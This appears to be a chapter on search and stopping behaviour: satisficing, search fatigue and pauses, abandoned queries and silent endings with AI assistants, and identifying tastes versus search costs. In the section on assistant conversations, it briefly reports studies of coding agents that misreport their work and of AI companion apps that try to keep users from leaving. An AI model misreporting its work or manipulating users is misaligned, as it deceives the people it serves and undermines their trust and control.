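
Most of these studies had to infer people's aspiration levels, but Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, asked people to type them in. They gave 48 people 100 problems each, with several hidden payoffs between 1 and 100 and no way to judge how likely each value was. People could take the lowest payoff for free, pay to see whether any payoff reached a level they chose, or pay to get the highest. They could repeat the second option with a new level. The study tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski, which says that people who want to limit how much they could regret their decision should set each new level halfway between the highest and lowest values that the best payoff could still have. A person who learns that some payoff reaches 50 should try about 75 next, and one who learns that none does should try about 25. This is a precise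 version of Simon's idea that aspirations rise with success and fall with failure.

People set levels only slightly above the midpoint. They followed the theory much less closely when deciding whether to satisfice. They took the free payoff without further checking in half of all problems, compared with 17.5 percent under the theory. Yet they earned more on average than they would have by following the theory, so they may have been aiming for a high average payoff instead of trying to avoid regret.

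Evidence from real purchases is less favourable to satisficing. In another lecture, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) sets out two predictions for records of what people looked at. A satisficer should choose the last option she looked at, unless she has seen everything, and she should be more likely to stop after a better find. Neither prediction held up well among online book shoppers. They sometimes went back to an earlier store, and whether they stopped did not depend on the price they had found. De los Santos and colleagues concluded from such data that people search more as if they had decided in advance how many stores to visit.

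But Dean warns that these data don't have much power to separate the models. Price is also an incomplete measure of what a book buyer wants. The buyers paid on average $1.99 more than the lowest price at the stores they had visited, so they probably cared about other things, such as delivery or trust in the seller. Someone who stopped at the first store she trusted would be satisficing, but her decision to stop might look unrelated to price.

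### What a satisficer's choice ranks

Suppose a learner knows that the flat hunter takes the first flat that meets a fixed standard, but doesn't know what the standard is. It can infer that the second flat met her standard and the first did not, and therefore that she prefers the second. It doesn't learn how the second flat compares with others that would have met her standard, because a flat worth 81 and a flat worth 99 would both have ended the search.

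More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Caplin and Dean show that if every order of the options is equally likely, a satisficer chooses each good-enough option equally often. A learner that counted her choices would infer that she likes the 81 as much as the 99. If the agent usually showed her the 81 first, the learner would infer that she prefers the 81.

Over many searches, the learner in effect gets a list of flats that passed and failed. From this it can infer her limits, such as the highest rent she will accept, but not how much she would value a flat that is far better than she requires. The model of Sandorf and colleagues can estimate such differences in value only because it assumes that people apply their threshold with some noise, so that better options pass more often. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates will be too.

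A satisficer's choice can be more informative when she fails to find what she wanted. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, point out that someone who keeps searching after seeing an option shows that it is below her standard. If she later chooses that option from another set, nothing in the set can have met her standard, because she would have taken the first option that did. She must therefore have looked at everything and taken the best. Suppose the flat worth 65 is still empty a month later, and she takes it when the agent offers it alongside three new ones. The learner can infer that she likes it at least as much as each of the other three. It couldn't have made that comparison if she had found a flat that met her standard.

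That inference depends on her standard having stayed the same. If she had lowered it from 80 to 60 after a month of bad viewings, she could have taken the flat worth 65 without looking at the others, and one of them might have been worth 95.

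## Stopping because of fatigue, and stops that are only pauses

A searcher's threshold can fall within an afternoon as well as over a month, because viewing flats is tiring. Economists model this fatigue as a search cost that rises with each viewing. The rule for when to stop stays the same, but the threshold falls each time. Fatigue wears off, so someone who stops because they are tired may start again later.

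### A threshold that falls

Suppose the effort of viewing a flat lowers the flat hunter's utility by 2 for the first viewing of the day, 4 for the second, 6 for the third and 8 for the fourth. The formula for the reservation utility then gives a different threshold for each viewing.

| Next viewing | Cost | Threshold | Best flat so far | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 80 | None | Views a flat worth 70 |
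| Second | 4 | 72 | 70 | Views a flat worth 40 |
| Third | 6 | 65 | 70 | Stops and takes the first flat |
| Fourth | 8 | 60 | | |

She still has to consider only the next viewing. If that one isn't worth its cost, the later ones, which cost more, aren't either.

A fixed threshold can't explain what she did, because the best flat she had found was worth 70 both when she carried on and when she stopped. If her threshold had been above 70 throughout, she would have gone to a third viewing, and if it had been below 70, she would have taken the first flat immediately. The learner can rule out a fixed threshold without knowing that the flat was worth 70, because the first flat was the best she had found on both occasions.

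If the learner does know the 70, it can also bound her costs as before. Her expected gain from another viewing was 30²/200, or 4.5, both times, so the second viewing cost her at most 4.5 and a third would have cost at least 4.5. The learner can tell that her cost rose but not by how much, since she would have made the same choices whether it rose from 4.4 to 4.6 or from 4 to 6.

Going back to an earlier option is therefore evidence of a falling threshold, but a tired searcher won't always go back. If the second flat had been worth 75, she would have taken it, and her log would have been consistent with a constant cost. If her costs kept rising by 2 with each viewing and she never preferred her current home, only about one search in seven would end with a return to an earlier flat. A learner that checked only those searches for fatigue would miss most cases.

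### Other reasons for going back

As with the online book shoppers, the threshold can also fall because the searcher has learned something. Suppose each viewing lowers the flat hunter's overall gain by 4, however many she has done. After the disappointing second flat, she decides that the best flats on the market are worth a little under 98 to her, not 100. Her expected gain from a third viewing, before subtracting the 4, is now just under 28²/196, or 4, so she stops and goes back to the first flat. This small change in her beliefs produces the same log as mounting fatigue would.

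*Learning while shopping* (Casner, 2020) tested this explanation in a laboratory experiment where people had to learn what was on offer as they searched. Their thresholds fell, as the theory predicts, and Casner concluded that learning may explain why people go back. Many participants also started with a high threshold, apparently to learn more about the market before settling.

She may also have returned for reasons unrelated to fatigue or learning. The remaining flats may have looked worse from their descriptions, so she expected less from a third viewing than she had from the second. She may have planned exactly two viewings, or seen everything the agent had. Her landlord may have rung. A learner has to rule these out before it can attribute her return to fatigue, and it can't do that from the order of her viewings alone.

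A searcher's behavior after a rest is more informative. If the flat hunter stopped because she was tired and went home without signing, a night's sleep would bring the cost of a viewing back down to 2 and her threshold back up to 80. The flat worth 70 would no longer be good enough, and she would start looking again. If she had stopped because good flats were rarer than she thought, sleep would not raise her threshold.

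### Shoppers who come back

Ursu, Zhang and Honka (2023), in *Search Gaps and Consumer Fatigue*, studied this pattern of stopping and resuming in online shoppers' browsing histories. They call the breaks "search gaps". The following figures come from UCLA Anderson Review's *Search Fatigue*, which summarises the 2020 working paper. The data covered more than 4,600 Dutch shoppers over ten weeks in early 2018, with nearly 430,000 clicks in nine categories of clothes and shoes. More than 40 percent of those who visited popular fashion sites took a break and then resumed their search. The average break lasted about a week, and the shoppers who took breaks took about three each.

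The researchers extended Weitzman's model to explain the breaks. Like Pandora, their shopper decides which option to look at next, but she also decides whether to look at it now or after a break. Each search raises the search cost of the next one, and a break resets that cost to its starting level, so she is more likely to take a break the more she has searched.

The working paper estimated that fatigue from visiting another site has ten times the effect of baseline search costs, which are the time and psychological burden of the visit itself. The published article's abstract says only that fatigue has the larger effect. Even so, in the working paper's simulations, halving fatigue changed behaviour only slightly. Shoppers visited over 1 percent more sites for shirts and blouses and over 4 percent more for shoes, and purchases rose by about 0.5 and 1.2 percent. One likely reason is that shoppers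 in the model can rest and come back, so fatigue affects when they search more than whether they do. Smaller sites gained most, because tired shoppers tend to stick to big, familiar ones.

The evidence that these shoppers were tired is indirect. Fewer than 15 percent of sessions ended with the shopper going offline. Shoppers usually moved on to social media or another leisure site, which suggests that they hadn't stopped to work. But someone bored with shoes, or who had just received a message from a friend, might do the same. The researchers also restricted the study to one season's clothes and shoes to reduce the chance that people were waiting for a price cut.

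Advertisements, not just recovery, may have brought shoppers back. In *Online Advertising as Passive Search*, Ursu, Simonov and An (2023) found that advertisements prompted more than half of all arrivals at clothing sites. A shopper who clicks on an advertisement a week after she stopped may have been willing to end her search there. However, clicks on advertisements were more common early in a search, so they are a less convincing explanation for why shoppers came back late in one.

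### Mistaking a pause for the end

Suppose the flat hunter sees the flats worth 70 and 40, feels tired and goes home without taking either. A learner that treats this as her final decision will wrongly infer that a viewing costs her at least 4.5, more than twice what one will cost her in the morning. Because she took nothing, it will also wrongly infer that she prefers her current home to both flats, even if that home is worth only 20 to her. If she comes back a week later and signs for the first flat, which she had apparently rejected, the learner may conclude that her tastes have changed.

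The Dutch figures suggest that this could happen often, since more than four in ten of the shoppers resumed searching after their first stop. A shopper who takes three breaks has four sessions. Although the usual cut-off of 25 or 30 minutes would separate these sessions correctly, a learner that treats each one as a complete search will record at least three decisions to stop for good that the shopper never made.

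Treating every stop as a pause would be wrong too, since 76 percent of the shoppers bought nothing during the ten weeks. Some of them may have been between sessions when the data ended, but others had presumably lost interest. When someone leaves, the learner can't determine whether she will return. Because breaks average a week, it may have to wait some time before treating her absence as a final stop.

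The system can still learn something about a person's tastes from an unfinished search, because those tastes influence what the person chooses to look at. *Consumer Search* (Honka, Seiler and Ursu, 2023) describes research on people who looked at products online and left without buying. Knowing which products they had looked at helped the company target advertising at them afterwards, and was more useful than knowing their demographics.

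### Deciding now or later

A tired or interrupted searcher must choose between taking the best option so far and coming back later. At the end of the flat hunter's afternoon, a third viewing would cost 6, which is more than the 4.5 she expects to gain. The same viewing tomorrow would cost only 2, for a net gain of about 2.5. She should therefore go home without signing if the delay, including any risk of losing the first flat, costs her less than that. She waits if the agent can show her another flat in the morning and the delay costs 1, but she signs for the flat worth 70 if the next viewing is a week away and the delay costs 5.

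She has the same tastes and is equally tired in both cases, but one log ends with a choice and the other with a pause. A learner without data on when she could have resumed searching might infer that she liked the flat more in one case than in the other.

*Search Fatigue, Choice Deferral, and Closure* (Ning, Villas-Boas and Yao, 2025) models this decision for someone whose search costs vary over time, possibly because of fatigue. When something interrupts her search, she either chooses based on what she already knows or puts off the choice. She is more likely to put it off if she can resume sooner or if she discounts the future less, because she then loses less by waiting. She is also more likely to put it off if interruptions are rare, because her next session is then more likely to last long enough for her to decide.

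This affects how a learner should interpret a purchase made just before a break. Someone whose phone rings constantly may take an adequate option because she doubts she will get another proper chance to look. Ning and colleagues also consider people for whom restarting a search is a burden, and people who differ in how well they know how much fatigue will affect them. If the flat hunter believed that every future viewing would be as tiring as the third one of a long day, she would sign for the flat worth 70 even if the agent could show her another in the morning.

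### Sellers who tire their customers

Fatigue depends on what there is to examine, and sellers control some of that. *Search Fatigue* (Carlin and Ederer, 2018) analyses a market in which sellers use this control to their advantage. Each firm sells one good product and can add worthless ones to its range. In each period, the consumer can compare everything on offer or buy from a firm at random. Her fatigue carries over from one purchase to the next, so comparing takes no effort when she is rested, but takes more effort the more products she examined in the previous period.

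Suppose the good product is worth 100 to her and each product she examines adds 10 to the cost of comparing next time. If she compares ten products, comparing them again in the next period would cost her 100, which is all she could gain. Four competing firms will therefore offer ten products between them, six of them worthless. When she is rested, she compares them all, and competition drives the price down to the cost of production. In the next period she is too tired to compare. She goes to a firm at random, and it directs her to its good product and charges her the full 100. Then she is rested again, and the cycle repeats.

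The buyer would like to spread her effort more evenly, but the firms have deliberately given her too much to examine. A monopolist would have no reason to offer worthless products, because it can charge her the full 100 without them.

A learner with data only from a shopper's tired periods could easily wrongly infer that she is loyal or wealthy, because she buys from the first seller she visits and doesn't seem to mind the price. The learner would also be wrong to treat her search cost as a fixed trait, since it depends on how many products the firms chose to show her.

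The alternation depends on the details of the theory. In a version where she incurs a separate search cost for each firm she visits, the cycle disappears if that cost is above zero when she is rested, because she then never searches and so never gets tired. Carlin and Ederer cite research on household electricity in Texas, which found that search costs varied over time and that customers went through periods of staying with their supplier. This fits their account, but it doesn't show that firms added tariffs in order to tire customers out.

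### Evidence from the laboratory

Experiments can measure thresholds more directly. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2009) had students wait at a screen for job offers that arrived at random, on average every 2 to 20 seconds depending on the round. Waiting cost them money. When an offer arrived, the clock stopped and, before seeing the offer, the student stated the lowest amount they would accept. The computer then accepted or rejected the offer based on that amount, so students did best by answering honestly. They knew the distribution of offers and couldn't go back to earlier ones.

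The threshold that would earn the most money was constant throughout each search. In their first search, students started with thresholds only about 2 percent above it on average. But they lowered their thresholds sharply as they waited.

Thresholds might have fallen because of the money students had already spent or because of the waiting itself, so Brown and colleagues ran two more versions with 38 students each. In one, offers arrived immediately but cost money. In the other, students had to wait but paid nothing. Thresholds fell in both, but only waiting produced a fall as steep as in the original experiment. The average search lasted 22 seconds, so the students can hardly have been exhausted. They seem to have found each further second of waiting more unpleasant than the last, which lowers a threshold as fatigue does. Fu, Sefton and Upward (2017), in *Social comparisons in job search*,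 also found that thresholds fell, at similar rates whether students searched alone or received feedback on a partner's search.

Caplin and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that thresholds fell while students worked through sums on a screen. Students in the job experiment had nothing to do but wait, which may become unpleasant faster than easy arithmetic. The measurements also differed. Brown and colleagues asked for a new threshold at every offer, which may have encouraged students to lower it. Caplin and colleagues inferred thresholds from choices and averaged them over many students, so they could have missed a small decline.

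A person may also search less on a later task out of habit. In *Persistence in Consumer Search*, Reinholtz (2014) asked 89 people to pick captions for three cartoons, from sets of 50, 150 and 250 captions. Half started with the smallest set, which was the easiest task, and half with the largest. Those who went from easy to hard searched more in total. He argues that people search thoroughly if the first task is easy and settle for something adequate if it is hard, then keep searching the same way. In a different task, short breaks made people more likely to change their approach. So if someone searches harder after a break, she may have recovered from fatigue, or the break may have made her reconsider how she was searching.

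Real job seekers seem to lower their standards more slowly than theory predicts. *A Contribution to the Empirics of Reservation Wages* compared the lowest wages unemployed people said they would accept with the predictions of a job search model. On average, the stated wages started too high and fell too slowly, perhaps because people misjudged their prospects or kept using their previous wage as a standard. These people searched for much longer than the students and could rest between applications.

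In the field data, online shoppers can leave for a week and return, but in that time they may also see new stock, new prices and advertisements. The experimenters kept the market constant, but neither Brown and colleagues nor Caplin and colleagues let students take a break and return to the same search, so their results can't show whether a threshold that has fallen goes back up after a rest.

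## Leaving without choosing anything

A person who leaves to rest may come back, but others leave for good without choosing anything. Their logs contain no chosen option for the learner to compare with the rejected ones. Some may have left because they already had what they came for, as often happens in web search.

### Queries without a click

Search companies learn from clicks which results to show first, and for a long time they counted a query without a click as a failure. That made sense when a results page was only a list of links, but less so once search engines began to put weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers on the page, where people could read them without clicking.

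In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda of Google used the term "good abandonment" for a query whose results page met the person's need, leaving no reason to click or search again. From one week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, they sampled queries that the person did not follow with a click or another query within 24 hours. They took 400 queries from phones and 400 from computers in each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each kind in China.

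Li and colleagues couldn't tell from the logs what people had wanted, so they judged each query by hand. They first asked whether an ideal results page could have met the query's most likely purpose. They marked "1 USD in GBP" yes. They marked "myspace.com" no because the person presumably wanted the site itself, and "Baby come back" maybe because a few lines of the lyrics might have been enough. The table gives the share of abandoned queries that they marked yes or maybe.

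| Country | Phones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

Li and colleagues then checked these queries against Google's actual results. On average, the results page clearly or possibly met the need for 70 percent of the phone queries and 56 percent of the computer queries. Web pages were slow and awkward to open on a phone in 2008, and Li and colleagues suggest that people used their phones for questions the results page could answer.

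They intended the figures in the table as upper limits, but their own experience suggests that even these may miss some cases. While watching a basketball game, one of them searched for "iupui", the name of one of the teams, and learned from the results page which university it was. He was satisfied and put his phone away. Their method would have counted that query as a search for the university's website and therefore as a failure.

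People may also stop searching for things that they don't expect to find. In China, local addresses and phone numbers made up the largest category of possible good abandonment on computers, but less than 3 percent of it on phones. Google often answered such queries badly there, and Li and colleagues suspect that phone users had stopped trying them. Like McCall's discouraged workers, these people don't search at all, so a learner has no decision to stop that it can interpret.

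### Telling good abandonment from bad

Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, tried to tell the two kinds apart from what people did on the screen before they left. They gave 60 people five questions that a results page could answer, such as a unit conversion or a recent sports score, and asked them to rate their satisfaction after each. They labelled a person's last query for a question good if the person was satisfied, and every other query bad. Of the 461 abandoned queries, 148 were labelled good.

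The researchers estimated reading time without eye tracking, by dividing the time among the items on the screen according to the area each one filled. An answer box that filled half the screen for four seconds was credited with two seconds of reading. Total time on the page had no clear relationship with satisfaction. Satisfied people tended to spend longer on answer boxes, relative to the size of the boxes, and to swipe less, but these correlations were only about 0.1.

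Williams and colleagues also tested their method on 3,489 abandoned queries that crowd workers had labelled from a digital assistant's logs. The table shows how often each method classified the abandonments correctly.

| Method | First study | Assistant's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Call every abandonment bad | 68% | 55% |
| Call it good unless the person rewrote the query | 61% | 53% |
| Use the query and the rest of the session | 73% | 64% |
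| Use reading time and gestures | 70% | 64% |
| Use all of these signals | 75% | 68% |

In the first study, the best method was only 7 percentage points more accurate than labelling every query bad. Part of its accuracy came from the researchers' labelling rule, which marked every query before the last one bad. Any query that a person rewrote was therefore labelled bad, and rewriting was the strongest single sign of dissatisfaction. The crowd workers' labels were uncertain too, since the first two workers to judge a query agreed only 73 percent of the time.

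The best method was right 59 percent of the time in the first study when it classified an abandonment as good, and 63 percent of the time in the assistant's logs. A learner that treated every abandonment classified as good as a success would be wrong about roughly two in five of them.

### When people give up on a page

In *Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search*, Abualsaud instead controlled the quality of the results and observed when people gave up on them. People who abandoned a page usually typed a new query, so the search continued. Abualsaud cites *Leaving So Soon?* for the finding that unsatisfactory results account for 41 percent of abandoned queries.

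The first experiment, published as *A Study of Immediate Requery Behavior in Search*, gave people results pages with only one useful result and varied its position. People were more likely to search again without clicking when the results were worse, but they seemed to take about the same time to decide.

Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, ran a similar experiment with an eye tracker. Twenty-four students used desktop computers to look up facts such as the year of the first Earth Day. When the useful result was at the top, 21 percent of them searched again without clicking. That share rose to 75 percent when the useful result was in tenth place and 92 percent when there was none. Each percentage comes from only 24 searches, so the exact values are uncertain.

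Most students who abandoned a page containing a useful result had hardly looked at that result. Students who looked at the useful result for at least a second clicked on it 88 percent of the time, while those who missed it or glanced at it for less than a fifth of a second searched again 85 percent of the time. A learner that treated abandonment as a rejection of everything on the page would therefore count as rejected many results that the person had never considered.

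Abualsaud and Smucker divided the students into "economic" users, who examined few results, and "exhaustive" users, who examined more. Economic users gave up on a page after an average of 5 seconds, and exhaustive users after 10. The division was somewhat arbitrary, because the students didn't fall into two clearly separate groups.

Students also gave up sooner when their query was vague. One student who needed the publication date of Louis Sachar's *Holes* typed only "holes novel", looked at three results and then added the author's name. On average, students abandoned a page after 5.5 seconds if their query was vague and after 7.7 seconds if it was specific. They seem to have known that a vague query was unlikely to bring up what they wanted. That made reading on less promising and a new query more promising, so even a patient person would leave sooner. A preference-learning system that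 considered only the time spent on the page might wrongly infer that the students were impatient.

In the third experiment, none of the results were useful. People left soonest when all the results were about the same wrong topic. For example, someone who wants to read about the Y combinator, a function in programming, might find only pages about the company Y Combinator. People were more willing to keep looking when the results covered several subtopics. This suggests that they used the results they had seen to judge the ones they hadn't, whereas Weitzman's model assumes options are independent.

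These experiments provide more evidence about leaving a page than about giving up a search altogether. In the eye-tracking study, the students were supposed to keep searching until they found an answer, which they then said aloud. On pages with ordinary Bing results, five of the 24 students read the answer directly from the page. A record of clicks alone would not distinguish these five from the three who found nothing they wanted and searched again.

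### When a conversation with an assistant ends

An AI assistant tries to answer the whole question itself, so a satisfied user often has nothing to click or choose. Someone whose program now works may close the window without a word, and so may someone who has given up on fixing it. Even a goodbye is unusual. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which is mainly about apps that try to keep people from leaving, found farewells in 23 percent of conversations in one chatbot dataset and about 12 percent in each of two others. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

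Zhao and colleagues, who built the Amazon system for finding failures, list an abrupt ending as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction. By that list, the system should send any such session for diagnosis. But their instructions for the model that detects dissatisfaction describe abandonment as a user giving up with words such as "Never mind", and the system gives it a weight of only 0.5. A session needs a score of 0.7 for diagnosis, so abandonment alone would not be enough, even if the model were certain of it.

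Their published test doesn't show which treatment is better. It used 75 invented conversations, 60 of them with a dissatisfied user. The detector classified every conversation correctly, but so did a model that was simply asked whether the user was dissatisfied. The task was easy because every dissatisfied user corrected the agent in words, so the test included no silent failures.

In one example, a clerk asks an agent to check a $45,000 invoice. The agent wrongly says that everything is in order, and the clerk pays the invoice. The clerk complains only after an audit finds the mistake. If the log had ended when the clerk first left, a learner would have had no sign that the answer was wrong, because the clerk didn't know yet either.

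Kongsilp decided that the shopping agent should learn nothing from silence. The later version of the judge also ignored users who settled for a poor result or moved on to another request without comment. Kongsilp tested both versions on 2,622 reactions from simulated shoppers. The share of give-ups and polite complaints mislabelled as success fell from 15.8 percent with the earlier judge to 1.0 percent with the later one. However, Kongsilp designed the later judge after seeing the earlier one fail with these shoppers, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of their polite exits, so it might do less well with other users.

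This caution also made the later judge miss more real successes. It detected 59 percent of plain acceptances, while the earlier version detected 70 percent. Over 60 days, the four agents that didn't collapse learned from only 10 to 13 percent of their good attempts.

The later judge failed for a different reason in a customer-service test. The simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order correctly, and they often thanked it sincerely when it hadn't. The judge correctly identified them as satisfied, but the agent had failed in 80 percent of the conversations the judge accepted.

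Zhao and colleagues' system recommends repairs for a human to review, so a false alarm mostly wastes the reviewer's time. But no human checks the accepted conversations that Kongsilp's agent trains on, so there is more reason to ignore unclear endings.

A system can also record the outcome as unknown. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an assistant what to buy. In 49, the user sent no relevant message after the advice, and in the other 18, the user didn't say whether they had bought anything or given up. The study doesn't count these cases as lost sales, because the users could have bought something later without telling the assistant.

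Silence is easier to interpret when the person's goal is known. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their students, counts a student's silence as abandonment only if it begins before the student reaches the goal. A general assistant often has to guess the goal.

Even a clear early exit depends partly on the user's patience. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, users who were impatient, sceptical or mainly interested in efficiency left early in 27 to 32 percent of sessions, compared with 12 to 19 percent for more tolerant users. A company that gained many impatient customers could therefore see more early exits even if its assistant had not got worse.

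### What people say before they leave

A learner can also look for signs of dissatisfaction in what people wrote before they stopped. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested this on 107 conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the users' 824 messages, 17.8 percent came directly after such an answer.

Saito and colleagues measured what share of the messages flagged by each method actually followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over strict and lenient settings. The best methods scored only about 33 percent, compared with 17.8 percent for random guessing. One of these methods scored 32 percent when it used the assistant's answer alone, so including the user's reply barely improved detection.

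The users' messages were often short or ambiguous. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram bio, replied only "SHORTER". Another pasted a line of code that seemed unrelated to the previous answer, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 model misclassified the change of subject as dissatisfaction.

Users often write neutral messages even when they have good reason to complain. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studied what users wrote after coding agents had misreported their work. About 40 percent of these messages expressed dissatisfaction, against 18 percent in a comparison sample, but 51 percent were neutral. Some dissatisfied users were still trying to solve the problem, including one who reported that a fix was "still failing" and offered to move the work to a Windows machine. A user who had lost hope might have left without writing anything.

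A complaint may also have causes other than a bad answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers two, unclear requests and the assistant's refusal to help, and calls such feedback "noisy as a learning signal" in its subtitle.

People seem more likely to mention a problem than a success. In the Google study, Nam and colleagues found negative sentiment in about 7 percent of turns and positive sentiment in about 1 percent. Their automatic sentiment labels matched human labels 75 percent of the time. If satisfied users rarely comment and dissatisfied ones sometimes complain, silence is some evidence of satisfaction. The strength of that evidence depends on how often dissatisfied users complain.

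Suppose one answer in five fails and satisfied users never comment. If half of the users with failed answers complain, about 11 percent of the silent users have a failed answer. If only a tenth complain, the figure is about 18 percent, barely below the 20 percent the learner would estimate without considering the silence. Logs of what users wrote can't show how many dissatisfied people said nothing.

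### Leaving for something the learner can't see

When someone leaves without choosing, they take their outside option, which is often missing from the log. Suppose again that the agent's descriptions give three flats reservation utilities of 90, 84 and 75. The flat hunter views the first and finds it is worth 65. This time the second is worth only 70, and she stops searching without taking a flat.

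If she follows Weitzman's rules, her current home must be worth more to her than the 70 she could have taken. It must also be worth more than 75, or she would have viewed the third flat, and less than 84, or she would not have viewed the second. A learner that knew the reservation utilities could infer that her home is worth between 75 and 84, but in practice it has to estimate the reservation utilities too.

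If her home were worth only 60, she would have gone to see the third flat, even with the same tastes and search cost. A learner that assumes everyone has an equally good home might wrongly infer that she stopped because she liked the flats less than other people do or found viewings more trouble. Her outside option could also improve during the search, for example if her landlord offered to lower the rent.

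In the simplest model, where she knows the market, all flats look alike in advance and every viewing costs 2, she should never give up partway. Her reservation utility is 80, so if her home were worth more than that, she would not have started looking. If it were worth less, she would continue until she found a flat worth at least 80 or had seen them all. If she leaves for good with flats still to see, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. She may have become tired or learned that good flats are rare, or something outside the search may have changed.

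This reasoning also assumes she gets nothing from an option just by looking at it. Viewing a flat doesn't give her a place to live, but reading an exchange rate may give someone everything they wanted. When someone leaves such a page without choosing anything, the learner can infer only that they didn't expect anything else on it to be worth the effort. That is true whether they found their answer or decided the page was useless.

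The outside options for someone using an assistant include asking a colleague, trying another assistant or doing the work themselves. If a competing assistant improved, people might leave their current one sooner even though its answers were as good as before. The company that makes the current assistant would see shorter conversations, but it would also see them if its assistant had started solving problems faster.

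## Separating tastes, search costs and expectations

Two people can stop searching at the same point for different reasons, even if neither is tired and both choose something. Suppose two women are looking for flats through the same agent. The first expects a flat to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, and each viewing costs her 2. The second expects anything from 50 to 100, and each viewing costs her 4. Each has found a flat worth 80 to her. The next flat has a 20 percent chance of being better for the first woman and a 40 percent chance for the second, and if it is better, the average improvement is 10 for both. The expected gain from another viewing is therefore 2 for the first woman and 4 for the second, which equals what the viewing would cost each of them.

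Both women have a reservation utility of 80, so if they value the agent's flats equally, they will stop at the same one. Their stops wouldn't show which woman finds viewings more of a burden, even if the learner were given those values. If it assumed that both women expect flats worth 0 to 100, it would estimate the second woman's search cost at 2, half the true figure.

An online shopper may stop searching because they expect little from the next option or because looking at it would take too much time or effort. Chen and Yao (2016) describe this ambiguity in *Sequential Search with Refinement*. The shopper's tastes are usually unknown to the learner too. Economists call this an identification problem because even unlimited data of the same kind would not solve it.

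### What the order of search adds

Ursu and colleagues explain how a learner can separate tastes from search costs if it knows the order in which many people looked at their options. They split the value of an option into two parts. A flat hunter can judge the first from the listing, which gives the rent, size and location. She discovers the second, such as noise or damp, only at the viewing.

A flat's reservation utility is then its value as judged from the listing, plus an allowance for what the viewing might reveal. The allowance shrinks as the search cost rises. If every viewing costs the same and has the same potential for surprises, the allowance is the same for every flat.

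Suppose three flats are worth 60, 54 and 45 based on their listings. Adding the allowance of 30 gives them reservation utilities of 90, 84 and 75. The argument has two steps.

1. The order of search reveals tastes. If viewings cost more, the allowance might fall to 20 and the reservation utilities to 80, 74 and 65, but she would still view the flats in the same order. The order therefore depends only on how she values what is in the listings. If people tend to view cheaper flats first, the strength of that tendency indicates how much they care about rent.
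2. The stopping rate reveals the search cost. With an allowance of 30, she stops after the first viewing only if that flat turns out to be worth at least 84. With an allowance of 20, 74 is enough. The share of people who stop after one viewing therefore rises with the search cost, and once the learner knows their tastes, only one cost fits the share it observes.

The first step fails if some options are longer shots than others, as in Weitzman's example of the two research projects.

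Ursu and colleagues extend the argument to options with different search costs. Suppose an attractive flat across town and a plainer one nearby have the same reservation utility, so people are equally likely to view either first. Those who view the distant flat first are more likely to stop after that viewing, because they have already made the trip and the flat is better on average. The learner can use this difference in stopping rates to work out how much taste and cost each contribute to the reservation utilities.

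### Cost relative to what a look might reveal

The second step assumes that the learner knows how much the flats could differ once someone views them. This spread affects stopping as much as the search cost does. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width w, and a viewing costs c, a searcher who knows the range stops at each new flat with probability

√(2c/w)

The average number of flats a person views depends only on the ratio of the search cost to the spread in the flats' values. Someone who pays 2 per viewing in a market where values span a range of 100 has a 20 percent chance of stopping at each flat and needs five viewings on average. The same is true of someone who pays 1 per viewing where values span a range of 50. A learner given only the number of flats people view can't distinguish these two cases.

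A short search can therefore mean that looking is costly or that there is little to gain from it. If the second woman is right that flats are worth 50 to 100 to her, she will need only 2.5 viewings on average. A learner that is given only the number of viewings and assumes a range of 100 will estimate her search cost at 8, twice the true figure.

In the model that Ursu and colleagues describe, the surprises follow a bell curve, and its exact shape could in theory separate cost from spread but rarely does in practice. Yavorsky, Honka and Chen (2020), in *Consumer search in the U.S. auto industry*, simulated 5,000 car buyers with a spread of 2 and tried to recover both quantities from their searches. Over 50 attempts, they recovered the buyers' tastes fairly well, but their typical estimate of the spread was about 0.02 and their estimate of the search cost was close to zero. Researchers therefore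 commonly set the spread to 1 and estimate only the cost.

The learner therefore can't express the search cost in money. Economists usually convert a preference into money by dividing its weight by the weight people put on price. This works for anything a person knows before searching, but not for a search cost that the learner can only express as a fraction of the spread. A cost of 2 percent of the spread is £20 if the best and worst flats differ by £1,000 in value to the flat hunter, and £4 if they differ by £200.

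Predictions about removing search costs have the same problem. If the flat hunter could inspect every flat for free, she would gain five times as much in the first case as in the second. A letting service would want to know which case it was in before deciding whether to pay for video tours. Ursu and colleagues advise against making such predictions when the researcher has simply chosen a value for the spread.

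The assumed spread can greatly affect the results. Liu (2021), in *Sequential Search Models*, estimated in dollars how much a hotel's position in Expedia's search results affects people's searches. Liu avoided assuming a particular spread by using only which of two hotels people looked at first, and put the effect at between 11 and 36 cents. Assuming a bell curve with a spread of 1, as is usual, inflated the estimate by at least $2.99.

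### Changing the cost but not the value

The learner can separate cost from spread if something changes the cost of a look without affecting what the look might reveal. Suppose the agent starts paying for taxis, which saves each of the two women 1 per viewing.

| | Expects 0 to 100 | Expects 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per viewing | 2 | 4 |
| Threshold | 80 | 80 |
| Threshold if each viewing costs 1 less | 86 | 83 |
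| Threshold if each viewing costs half as much | 86 | 86 |

With the taxis, the first woman would turn down a flat worth 84 and the second would take it. Halving the cost for both would leave them indistinguishable, so it isn't enough to know that viewings have become cheaper by the same proportion.

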